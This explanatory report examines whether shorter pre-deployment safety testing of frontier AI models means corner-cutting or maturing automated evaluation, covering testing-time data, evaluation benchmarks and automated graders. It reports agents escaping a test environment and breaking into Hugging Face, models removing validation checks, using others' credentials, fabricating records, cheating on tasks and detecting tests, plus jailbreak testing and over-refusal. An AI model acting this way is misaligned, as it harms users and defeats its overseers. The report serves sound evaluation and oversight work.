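# Shorter Safety Testing of AI Models: Corner-Cutting or Maturing Evaluation Pipelines?

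## The dispute over shorter testing

Pre-deployment testing is the set of safety checks an AI developer runs on a new model before releasing it. These checks matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Two years later, people who tested OpenAI's newest models said they had only days. OpenAI answered that software now does some of the work, so it can test faster without testing less. People still disagree about whether this is true of OpenAI and other developers.

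### What testers check before a release

The work has roughly five parts, though in practice they overlap.

Capability tests measure whether a model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three such areas that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI systems to improve AI systems. The Decoder noted in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o for one biological test, training the finished model further on specialised data, and that the model could then solve a specific biological task.

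A model with a dangerous ability may still be fit for release if it refuses to help people who would misuse that ability. Safeguard tests check whether the refusals and filters hold. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article, gives the example of a tester trying to jailbreak a model by wording a request so that the model provides instructions for a bioweapon instead of refusing.

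Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody asks it for anything harmful. A tester can set a task that the model could pass by cheating, then check whether it cheats and whether its written reasoning mentions the cheating. The second check matters to OpenAI because, as *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat.

Red-teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to make a model or its safeguards fail before somebody else does. It differs from the other tests mainly in method, because red-teamers pursue a goal instead of working through a fixed list of questions. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside a sealed research environment, or to contact other AI agents (models that act on their own with software tools) that the environment should prevent them from contacting.

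In outside review, an organisation other than the developer examines the model or the developer's evidence. For example, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is examining whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

At OpenAI, test results go to the internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends release, more testing or stronger protections, and the company's leadership decides. The tests now have to cover more than they used to. In 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practice fits new laws in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation of people and loss of human control over a model.

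### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, for which its reporters spoke to eight people. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (Investing.com, 2025) described them as familiar with the matter, and JikGuard described them as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. The eight said OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with several months previously. They also said the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for finding and reducing risks.

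The model at issue was OpenAI's then-unreleased o3, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Observers expected its release within a week, which would have left some testers less than a week for their checks, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important", said one person testing o3, who called the new practice reckless. Another tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, thought that more powerful models called for more caution. The sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

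By comparison, press accounts agree that GPT-4 was tested for six months, although Windows Central gives that figure as a maximum ("up to six months"). One person with knowledge of the tests said that testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months, a detail critics have cited ever since. If that is right, a week of testing by the methods of the time would have missed them. A week might be enough now, because an automated test written after the discovery might find the same ability in an afternoon. Neither Windows Central nor JikGuard names the capabilities, so readers can't tell whether such a test would find them.

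Some of the complaints were about how OpenAI used its testing time. The company had committed to testing customised versions of its models, fine-tuned on special data to reveal the worst they could do, such as helping to make a virus more transmissible. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised the commitment and said that if the company was not keeping it, "the public deserves to know". A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through development, and then released a different version. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that no law required developers to tell the public what their models could do. This was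 true in the United States and Britain, where companies had voluntarily promised to let government institutes run some tests.

OpenAI responded to most of this. It said that it had made its testing more efficient by automating part of it, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks and took measures against them. It said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It also said that no common standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, spoke of "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story shortly afterwards, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which the company had published four days after the Financial Times article.

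Both sides agree that testers got less time, since OpenAI's reply cited automation as the reason it could allow less. But the figures of "days" and "six months" come from anonymous people, some of them plainly alarmed, and describe only how long testers had access to a model. No press account of the story measured how much checking a developer did in total.

### Two accounts of the same change

According to the corner-cutting account, testing got shorter because developers dropped or rushed worthwhile checks to meet release dates. However short the testing was, the account is false for a given release if the developer didn't drop or rush any checks, if the checks it dropped or rushed weren't worth doing, or if it did so for a reason other than the release date.

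The maturing-pipeline account is that testing got shorter because the same checks, or better ones, now take less time. This is false for a release if the quicker checks would miss something the slower ones would have caught, or if the quicker checks are just as good but the developer ran fewer of them.

Three premises support the maturing-pipeline account, and OpenAI has been the most explicit about them.

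1. Automation. Software can put a large set of test questions to a model and grade the answers with little human work. OpenAI wrote in 2025 of a "growing suite of automated evaluations", with slower studies by human experts to confirm that the suite measures the right things.
2. Small steps. Developers now improve models more often, and sometimes without a major new training run. A model that differs only a little from one already tested should need fewer fresh checks, because some of the earlier results still apply.
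3. Reused infrastructure. Question sets, grading programs and secure test environments outlast the model for which somebody built them. On this view part of GPT-4's six months went into making tools that the testers of later models could take off the shelf.

The critics rest their case on three premises of their own.

1. Elicitation. This is the work of prompting, equipping or training a model so that a test shows the most it can do. It needs custom data, experiments with fine-tuning and outside specialists, and Adler's worry was that a company which skips it will underestimate the worst risks.
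2. New risks. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, told ZDNET that the "surface area for flaws" grows as models gain access to live data and software tools, and as people turn to them for therapy, companionship or security code. Making such uses safe, he said, can take a good deal of time and experts from dozens of fields.
3. Outside review. Independent testers have to get access, learn how the model behaves and report what they find while the developer can still act on it. Longpre put this above the number of days. More time was important, he said, but letting in real third parties was more important, because no internal team could cover all the uses and languages.

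The critics' premises don't contradict the companies', so both accounts can easily be partly true. A developer can run its old tests well in a tenth of the time while the new model has an ability that nobody has written a test for. The dispute is about how much each premise matters in a given release.

Suppose that testing falls from 180 days to 10, and that the old checks would take 40 days with current tools. Faster work then accounts for 140 of the 170 days saved, and omitted work for the other 30, so the maturing-pipeline account explains most of the days saved. But if the developer skipped those 30 days of work to meet a release date, and human specialists would have found a dangerous ability in that time, the corner-cutting account explains the part that matters for safety. This calculation requires knowing how long the old checks would take with current tools. For o3, press accounts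 give only rough equivalents of the 180 and the 10, and none of the 40.

Both accounts can also be false. A developer under no deadline pressure may drop a check because it found nothing in several models in a row, which shortens testing without cutting corners or improving the tools.

### The positions in late 2026

By the end of 2026 OpenAI was describing its own pace differently. In July it reported, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests. It also conceded in the paper that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and that tests designed for short tasks may miss failures in long ones. This concession comes close to the critics' premise about new risks.

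The same month, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI tightened its rules for training and testing. In August, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. On 18 November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new requirements, which include a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, "slow the pace of model releases". By then it had paused some training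 and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

A slower release does not necessarily mean longer testing. Many of the new requirements apply while a model is still in training or in use inside the company, so a model could wait months for a secure environment and then go through the same few days of checks before launch. OpenAI's November statement therefore does little to settle what happened to o3 in April 2025, but it does commit the company to the view that some safety work takes calendar time and that a release should wait for it.

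California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These allegations fit the corner-cutting account, though they concern the conditions of the testing more than its length. No court has yet tested them, as The Vanguard USA noted in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, and OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has faced.

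Outside review is also in dispute. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work as "embedded assessors" on its models and training. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

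The two sides have moved closer on competition. The testers said in 2025 that competition was shortening their work. At the start of December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common safety standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards are sufficient each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, such standards would keep more careful developers from being put at a disadvantage. The company said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its own pause, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to anything comparable.

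## What the number of testing days measures

The Financial Times's sources measured safety testing in days and months, as most people who discuss it do. These figures are the calendar time between the start and end of testing, however much work people did in it. But safety depends on how hard the testers looked, which failures their tests could have caught, and whether anyone had time to think about the results before the release. The number of days is a fair guide to these things only if they increase with it, and they often don't.

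### Four things that days stand in for

Tester-hours, the total hours people spend testing, depend on the number of testers as much as on the number of days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, once had a single evaluator work on site at Anthropic for three weeks, or 15 days at five days a week. Microsoft's AI Red Team also spent several weeks testing GPT-5 before its release, but with more than 70 experts, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Even if each expert had worked only one day, the team would have done more than four times as much work as METR's evaluator.

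*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares short and long testing periods by assuming that an outside evaluator's staff stays the same size, so that more days mean more expert hours. This assumption is reasonable for a comparison in principle, but it is harder to apply to real releases because only Microsoft's entry in miclchen's collection gives a head count.

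The second quantity is the computing used to run the model. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in three attempts out of ten. A tester who lets it try once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and may then conclude that it lacks the ability. If ten copies try at once, and their attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3%. The extra computing makes the result much more reliable without adding time or staff, though the test still covers only that one task.

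Coverage is the share of a model's possible kinds of failure that a set of tests can detect. Running the same tests for more days doesn't raise it. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its tests had missed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. Another month of the same tests would probably not have helped, because they could not detect those failures. A team can raise coverage without more time or computing by replacing a test that every recent model has passed easily with one for a danger nobody had checked for.

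Finally, interpreting the results takes time, because a low score can mean either that a model lacks an ability or that the testers set up the test badly. METR stopped testing two OpenAI models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released both on 12 September. METR had worked with o1-mini for 12 days and with o1-preview for only 6, but OpenAI had three days to consider the final results for each. If OpenAI had delayed the release by two weeks without running another test, it would have had 17 days to consider them, with no change in tester-hours, computing or coverage. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warned that the teams who run and review tests of dangerous abilities often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely.

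### Published access times

Some developers publish testing times in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and their results, and some outside evaluators publish them in their own reports. The table below draws on miclchen's collection of testing times from both sources. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that is itself included in the collection, did the research. Miclchen spot-checked and corrected the entries, and advises checking the original documents for verified figures. The collection ends with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

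The table includes two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks.

| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Published time | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | No access time; recruiting began about 7 months before release | Start of recruiting |
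| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | Access |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release | Inferred from the dates of the red-teaming |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for o1-mini) | Access until METR stopped testing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Period in which METR did most of its work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
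| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Work; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | From first access to release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | Testing; testing window |
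| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | Testing time; testing window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Assessment of two checkpoints |

The last column matters most when comparing GPT-4 with its successors. According to its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but the card doesn't include how long any of them had the model. The "six months" in press accounts probably covers a whole programme of work by many people. The 7 days for GPT-4.5 are how long one organisation had access to one checkpoint. Because the two numbers measure different things, dividing one by the other doesn't show that testing became about 25 times shorter.

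Testing dates can also mislead when they extend past a model's release. GPT-4o's red-teamers worked from early March to late June 2024, nearly four months, but OpenAI released the model on 13 May, so more than a third of that period wasn't pre-deployment testing.

OpenAI said METR's work on o3 lasted 15 days, while METR wrote of "only three weeks". These figures may not conflict, because three weeks contain 15 working days and OpenAI may have counted working days while METR counted calendar weeks. By either count, METR had longer than the "days" that the Financial Times's sources described. The newspaper's claim can still be true, since it was about some testers and METR may not have been one of them.

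Counting working days also changes the comparison between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI spent 8 days on Opus 4.5, starting on Thursday 13 November 2025, but that period included a weekend and so had about six working days. It spent 3 working days on Opus 4.6. Its testing time therefore fell by about half, which is still a large cut but smaller than the nearly two-thirds implied by comparing 8 days with 3.

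### Access time, working time and total testing time

Access time is how long an evaluator has the model before release. Working time is the part of that time the evaluator spends testing. Total testing time runs from the first safety check anyone runs on the model to the last one before release, including the developer's own tests.

GPT-5 is the case with the most published dates. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so METR may have had access for four weeks, though miclchen notes that access could have ended before release day. METR worked on the model for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them. Microsoft's team and OpenAI also tested GPT-5, each over its own period. Total testing time must therefore have been at least three weeks, and the table gives no upper limit.

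Evaluators can have access to a model for much longer than they spend testing it. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The model was released on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. CAISI described its week with Claude Opus 4.5 as including at least two or three days of red-teaming. Descriptions of the same testing period can also differ. Charnock and colleagues give the time outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "less than a week" in a footnote and as one week in the body of the paper.

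Outside testers can therefore have a short access time even when total testing time is long. A developer could spend three months testing a series of checkpoints itself and then give outsiders the last one for a week. The table would show 7 days. That would be a good reason to complain about outside review, but it would be weak evidence of how thoroughly the developer had tested the model.

The table also leaves out every release for which nobody published a figure, and these may differ from the rest. If ten models come out and four have published access times of 7, 8, 15 and 21 days, the median of those four is 11.5 days, halfway between the middle two. The median for all ten would be zero if the other six had no outside testing, and 28 days if they had 28 days each.

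It is hard to tell whether the missing testing times are longer or shorter than the published ones. A developer has little reason to advertise a two-day window, which would make the published times too long on average. But evaluators often mention time as a limit on their findings, so short windows may be more likely to appear in their reports. All 13 rows come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind has only one. The table is better for checking a claim about a particular model than for estimating an industry average or trend.

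### An example: 60 days of work in a 7-day window

In a hypothetical example, one team would need 60 days to run all the checks on a new model in sequence. Software can do 40 of those days' work 20 times faster, in 2 days. The other 20 days are work that only people can do, such as reading through records of the model's behaviour and judging what they mean. With the software, the whole job takes 22 days.

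The general formula is

T = h + a / s

where T is the time needed, h is the number of days of human work, a is the number of days of work that software can take over, and s is how many times faster the software does it. Raising s shrinks only the second term. With infinitely fast software the job would still take 20 days, so the largest possible saving from faster software is two-thirds of the original time. To get down to 7 days through automation alone, at 20 times the speed, software would have to take over about 56 of the 60 days.

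If the developer reports 7 days of testing, the automated tests could easily have fit into that time, but 20 days of human work done in sequence could not.

The developer may have run the human work in parallel. Three teams could finish 20 days of work in 7 days while the automated tests run, without reducing tester-hours. This works only for tasks that can be split up. A specialist who needs the first results to design a follow-up test still has to wait for them.

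Or the developer may have done some of the work on a checkpoint before the 7 days began. The total testing time is then longer than reported, and the value of the early work depends on how closely the checkpoint resembled the released model.

The third possible explanation is that the developer dropped some of the work, and it is the only one of the three that can be corner-cutting. It includes rushing, because a single team that gets through only a third of the records in the time it has drops the other two-thirds.

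All three explanations produce the same published figure. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know how many people did the human work, which version of the model they worked on and when, and which planned checks were not finished. Microsoft's work on GPT-5 offers some evidence of the first two, since the team had more than 70 experts and tested several checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to the third. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of it because the necessary experiments were expected to take a long time. Some useful outside work was therefore not done before the release, though Anthropic may have done similar work itself.

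### Published benchmarks for testing time

The best-known benchmark is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to give both their own evaluation teams and independent outside evaluators enough time to design or adapt tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" (four calendar weeks) as an appropriate period for most of the serious risks it covers and most testing methods.

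The Code gives 20 days only as an example. The underlying duty is to allow time that suits the risk, the test method and how new the method is. A signatory could therefore defend a shorter period, but it would have to explain why its case was unusual. Charnock and colleagues write in places as though the Code required 20 days.

The Code also treats time as only one of several resources. Signatories must provide enough computing for long and repeat runs, enough staff, and engineers to find faults that might make a model look less capable than it is. A developer that allowed 20 days but supplied too little computing would still not meet the Code's requirements.

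GPT-5 is the only model in the table since o1-preview whose dates could meet the benchmark. METR first had access on 10 July, and there were 20 weekdays from then to the day before release, but METR's work took only about 15 working days. The windows of about a week for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 are less than half the benchmark, even with the most generous count of working days.

The second benchmark is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the standard as covering the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. The Forum wrote that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to complete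 the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel".

This is a weaker statement than the Code's, which covers most evaluations. A developer that presents a model as a modest update could argue that the AEF-1 figure doesn't apply to it. The agreement on 20 days may also mean less than it seems, because the Code came out first and gives no calculation behind the number, so AEF-1 may have adopted it without separate evidence. Evaluators also have an interest in longer access, since it makes their work easier and their findings better supported, though they know best how long the work takes.

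Charnock and colleagues thought that evaluators with one to three weeks could usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they would rely on existing tools and have little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They also acknowledged that longer access requires developers to assign staff to support it and may force them to delay a release. A model can also change so much over 20 business days that evaluators end up testing a version too different from the one released.

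The third benchmark concerns what happens after the tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then proposed STREAM, a standard for how developers report their tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its checklist includes whether the report states how long people had to interpret the results before the model was deployed, and whether it describes any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

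As worded, the first of these items calls for disclosure but sets no minimum, so a developer that allowed one afternoon and reported it would answer the question as fully as one that allowed a month. McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. The disclosure would still be useful, since the time for interpretation in the examples above had to be worked out from scattered dates.

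STREAM and AEF-1 come partly from the same people. METR staff contributed to both, and two of STREAM's authors, Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, are also listed as AEF-1 authors in the citation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, instead describes outside assessments as "fit-for-purpose" and says its member firms carry them out "where appropriate". This wording leaves a developer much more room to decide how long an assessment should last.

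Evaluators with a fixed number of days may avoid following up an unexpected finding if it would keep them from completing their planned tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* raises this problem in connection with reviews inside a company, and describes an alternative in which the review ends when the evaluators have met criteria set in advance. The criteria could be completing a list of tests and writing down a conclusion, or gathering enough evidence to answer each question with an agreed level of confidence. Developers and evaluators might then disagree about whether the evidence was sufficient, but the disagreement would be about what the tests had established, which a count of days can't show.

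## Automated tests in place of human testers

In the formula T = h + a/s, automation can shorten only the work that software can do. The case for automation therefore depends on how large that share of the work is and on whether automated tests catch what human testers would have caught. OpenAI argued for automation in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

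OpenAI's argument starts with the pace of its releases. If each new model needed months of expert work, the testers would fall further behind with every release. OpenAI wanted tests that could cover twice as many models without needing twice as many people.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides capability tests into two kinds. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that measure a proxy for a dangerous ability, such as answers to expert-written questions about fixing problems in a laboratory process. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, the score at which a model may have become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Deep dives are slower studies that check the automated results, and they can include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by independent evaluators.

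The strongest form of the argument is that experts should spend their time on the test and not on each model. Laboratories treat thermometers this way. Someone calibrates the instrument against a reliable standard, and a technician can then take a thousand accurate readings. If experts have shown that a low score on the biology questions goes with an inability to help a novice make a weapon, they don't have to show it again for the next model. The developer can also run the questions during training, when problems are easier to fix, and give every model the same ones.

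A set of automated test questions still produces scores after its calibration is out of date. The argument for relying on automated tests therefore depends on continuing in-depth testing by humans.

Developers differ in how much they rely on automatically graded questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the biological-risk tests in developers' model cards. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

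### How an automated suite works

Somebody has to write the situations that a model will face in automated tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how this was done for an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). For each category of harm, people at three outside companies supplied 100 conversations. Sixty were single prompts, 15 at each of four levels of harm, and 40 were longer exchanges. In about half of the conversations, the user tried to get around the model's safety limits. People also labelled how harmful each message was, and AI models checked the labels.

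A model can write test scenarios faster than people can, but people may have to rework them. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had Claude Sonnet draft a test for Claude Opus 4 from a set of fictional office emails. Scale AI's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* reports that Opus 4 immediately recognised it as a test, and did so again after another model changed all the names. Scale AI's staff then added ordinary emails, such as IT tickets, and made the incriminating ones subtler. After a few more rounds, Opus 4 stopped mentioning a test in its reasoning. Its behaviour still differed from what Anthropic had found with a similar story, possibly because Anthropic's version let the model operate a computer and ruled out peaceful solutions more explicitly.

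Testing a model in longer conversations requires a user who replies to it, and software can simulate that user too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gave its simulated users personas, objectives and typing errors. Five experts then rated how realistic the users were on a ten-point scale, without being told which models were involved.

Software saves the most time in running the tests. In October 2024 Newton Cheng, who led cybersecurity testing on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, clicked a button to launch a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to break into a simulated target. One copy reported success within minutes, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*.

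Cheap runs also let testers give a model several attempts at each task, which can change the result greatly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, but the score rose to about 0.72 when it was recalculated to allow several attempts, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Someone still has to decide what counts as a pass. Anthropic once planned to pass a model on a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily, according to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*.

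A program then grades the results. If the answer is checkable, a fixed rule is enough. For a coding task, the grader can run the code and see whether it works. Rules are fast and consistent, but they can penalise an answer their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer than the expected one. Rules can also pass an answer that a model reached in the wrong way. After Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved checking process flagged 11 unintended solutions in a test of web research. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct when Anthropic reran the problems without the leaked material, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

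No simple rule can grade an open-ended reply to someone in distress, so developers use another AI model as the judge. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that such judges may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers and favour models from their own company. For instance, a judge may mark a reply as safe because it contains a warning, even if dangerous details follow. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for using very similar models as judges when it assessed Opus 4.8.

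### Checking the grader

People have to check an AI judge's grades, though they can do it on a sample. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations, compared Claude Opus 5.5's grades with human ones on 300 transcripts. The grades matched on safety in 269 cases (89.7%), on helpfulness in 264 (88.0%), and on both in 261.

The researchers behind *TACT-Bench* (2026) asked their judge, GPT-4.1, a narrower question. Given 100 transcripts in which an assistant had done nothing forbidden, had it explicitly refused the forbidden request? Two people answered the same question without seeing the judge's verdicts, and on average they agreed with it 95% of the time. Some agreement would arise by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

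κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The judge found 58 refusals and 42 non-refusals. Two graders who answered at random in those proportions would agree about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

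Suppose people take half an hour to write each of 1,000 test scenarios, or 500 hours in total, and the developer runs each scenario ten times. Grading the 10,000 transcripts by hand, at five minutes each, would take 833 hours. If a model grades them all and people check 300, the checking takes 25 hours. Human work falls from 1,333 hours to 525 for the first release, and from 833 to 25 for the next release if it uses the same scenarios. Much of the saving therefore comes from reuse, and it shrinks whenever the scenarios need replacing.

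If the judge in the same suite erred on safety as often as its grades differed from the human ones in *DailySafe*, about 1,030 of its 10,000 grades would be wrong. If the model misbehaved in only 100 transcripts, the errors would outnumber the real failures by about ten to one. The error rate might be lower where most transcripts are plainly harmless. Even so, a suite like this is much better at detecting large differences in how badly models behave than at ruling out a rare failure, unless people reread the transcripts that the judge flags.

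A computer can compare scores with a threshold almost instantly, but choosing the threshold and interpreting a score that falls just short of it take judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next biological risk level, but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

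### Auditing agents and human reviewers

A fixed test suite can only find the failures that its writers thought of. Some newer tools use a model to search for others. In Anthropic's Petri, an auditor model writes scenarios and carries on a long exchange with the model under test, including the use of software tools. OpenAI gives its auditing agents a lot of computing power, and they can change a task, watch how the model responds and adjust their next attempt.

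These agents have found behaviour that goes well beyond wrong answers. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models used other people's credentials to complete tasks and removed validation checks that were in their way. They also tried to get out of a restricted environment to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the fixed test suite, OpenAI confirms the finding and writes a new fixed test. OpenAI still needs fixed tests to compare models, because an agent that adapts to each model tests each one differently.

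Someone also has to choose what an auditing tool tests for. In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool for automated behaviour tests, with results for four behaviours: flattering the user, sabotage, self-preservation and bias in the model's own favour. Medical safety wasn't one of them, as amaljithkuttamath noted in *Three Behavioral Evals on Claude's Medical Safety*, so he wrote three medical tests.

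Human reviewers have caught problems that a developer's own assessment missed. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and pointed to some low-severity misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, which gave METR the impression that there might be more. A few cases can't show how much the assessment missed overall, but they do show that it was less sensitive than a clean result would suggest.

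Experts can also judge how useful an ability is in practice. Anthropic had specialists work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, with 16 participants in each, according to passages from its system card that thezvi quotes. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the same exercise, the model overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. Questions with fixed answers would be unlikely to reveal this combination of real help and poor judgement.

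A fair comparison of human testers and automated tests would give both the same model, budget and deadline, and count the distinct failures each found. OpenAI, METR and Anthropic didn't set out to do this. Their findings suggest that automated tests are better at trying many variations and people are better at noticing what matters, but they don't show how many failures a developer would miss by relying on automated tests alone.

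AI models may also take over some of the expert's judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced TASTE, a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Kumari reported that the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. That is far below the agreement in *TACT-Bench*, where the judge only had to recognise a refusal. Expert judgement therefore looks much harder to automate than grading.

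### Single prompts and refusal rates

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised this approach in *Building strong safety evaluations*, a paper on how to design, run and report safety tests. The company observed that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

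Anthropic's first objection was to refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get an excellent score but fail the people who most needed a reply. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company counts a bare refusal to someone in crisis as a failure. Anthropic recommended measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

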